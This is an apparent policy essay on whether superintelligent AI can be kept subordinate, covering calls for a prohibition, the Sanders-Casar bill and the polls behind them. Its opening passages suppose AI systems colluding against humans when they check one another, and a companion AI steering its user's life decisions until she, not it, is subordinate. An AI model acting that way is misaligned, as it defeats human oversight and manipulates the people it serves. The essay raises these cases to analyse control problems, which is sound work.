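Someone can know more than her employer and still be his subordinate. People hire accountants who understand tax far better than they do. The accountant serves her client's ends, and he can dismiss her. He can also ask a second accountant if her advice looks odd. A tax inspector may examine the return, and a court can punish her for fraud. These checks work because plenty of other people know as much as she does, or can find out what she did.

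Superhuman medical systems are similar. Doctors can test their recommendations in trials, and patients can see whether they recover. No person could act as the second accountant for a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. Another machine might, but people would need a way to know that the two machines didn't share faults or cooperate against humans. So people can keep narrow superhuman systems subordinate fairly well, but nobody yet knows how to do this with a general one.

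Suleyman seems to partly agree. He says that domain-specific systems pose less severe control problems, and acknowledges that more dangerous versions of superintelligence may develop faster. But one of his three examples is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, act and be productive, and would push back in their best interests. Such a companion is a general assistant, and it needs some idea of what is good for its user. If it persuades a woman not to leave her job, and then not to leave her husband, it is hard to say whether she or the assistant is subordinate.

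### Who has called for what

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The campaign began on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute, more than 71,000 people have signed the statement. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense, because it only asks for adequate safety measures.

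In March 2026 a coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which repeats that demand as one of its 33 principles. Others include an off-switch for powerful systems, liability for developers and a ban on legal personhood for AI. The coalition drafted the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, supported the spirit of the declaration but added that nobody should treat the adoption of AI as inevitable.

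Suleyman signed the declaration too, although he had formed a "superintelligence team" at Microsoft four months earlier. The two are consistent if what his team builds doesn't count as superintelligence, but the declaration never defines the word.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a milder position than the Statement's signatories, who want developers to stop until its conditions are met. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he urged developers to approach the frontier more carefully. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and the news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI.

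Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it in the Senate and the House on 23 and 24 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees of leading AI companies supported it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

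*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, covered AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned general human-level systems as well. The later release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" people across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, however narrow, which makes sense because a machine that could only design plagues might be as dangerous as a superintelligence.

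The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the threshold for "advanced" at 10²⁵ calculations during training. Outside estimates are that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice that, so the pause would affect every leading developer. People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The pause has no fixed end, so a government that disliked AI could prolong it by not hiring the department's staff.

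Neither version has left committee. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, as HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reported. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on them to put a ban and a pause at the top of their agenda. But the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto it.

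### What the polls asked

Supporters of a prohibition say the public agrees with them. Their main evidence is two American polls by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement and signed the declaration.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. After reading short descriptions of the terms, 64 per cent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, then said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone outside the 5 per cent, even people who were unsure.

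The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online in February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Sixty-nine per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 9 per cent disagreed. Respondents also chose between two visions of AI, one with human control, protected children, strong privacy and accountable companies, and the other with fast progress and no heavy rules. Eighty per cent chose the first and 10 per cent the second, but someone who chose the first to protect children may have no opinion about superintelligence.

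Independent polls are less specific. The institute's 2025 report cites three from that spring. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 69 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. YouGov found that 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race. In a Pew poll, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These results support the claim that Americans distrust the companies and want more regulation, but they don't show that most want a prohibition.

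None of these questions made people choose between safety and a benefit they might lose. A pollster could ask whether developers should delay by five years a system that might cure most cancers, if the delay cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent. Some people who say "not until it is proven safe" would oppose that delay, particularly if they had cancer.

### Who should decide?

Whether the risk is 2 per cent or 20 is a factual question, and even a perfect poll couldn't answer it, because most voters have no more evidence about it than about the safety of a bridge. But how much risk to accept for the sake of longer lives, and whether people should remain in charge even if that means less wealth, are judgements about goals, which engineers can't settle. The people who will bear the consequences have a much better claim to make those judgements than whoever is best at building the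 machine.

The Statement's two conditions roughly divide the decision between scientists, who judge safety, and the public, who judge whether to go ahead. The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would count them. A strict reading would make the temporary prohibition permanent if a tenth of researchers always dissented, while a loose reading would let a government appoint a panel that agreed with it.

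If 60 per cent of voters approved a launch with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the other 40 per cent would face that risk without having consented to it. Democracies often impose risks on minorities, for example when they set speed limits, but voters who regret a speed limit can change it. They couldn't reverse a failed launch and might not be able to reverse a successful one, which is a good reason to require more than a bare majority before launching. Prohibition is easier to undo, although that would come too late for people who had died while it lasted.

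Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. An American majority can decide what American companies may build, but people in Lagos or Jakarta would live with the result and have no vote on it. An international agreement would represent them better and make it harder for a developer to escape a ban by moving abroad. Bostrom fears that a ban under such an agreement could become permanent, since nobody could continue the work elsewhere. Negotiators could reduce that danger by making the ban lapse after, say, ten years unless governments voted to renew it.
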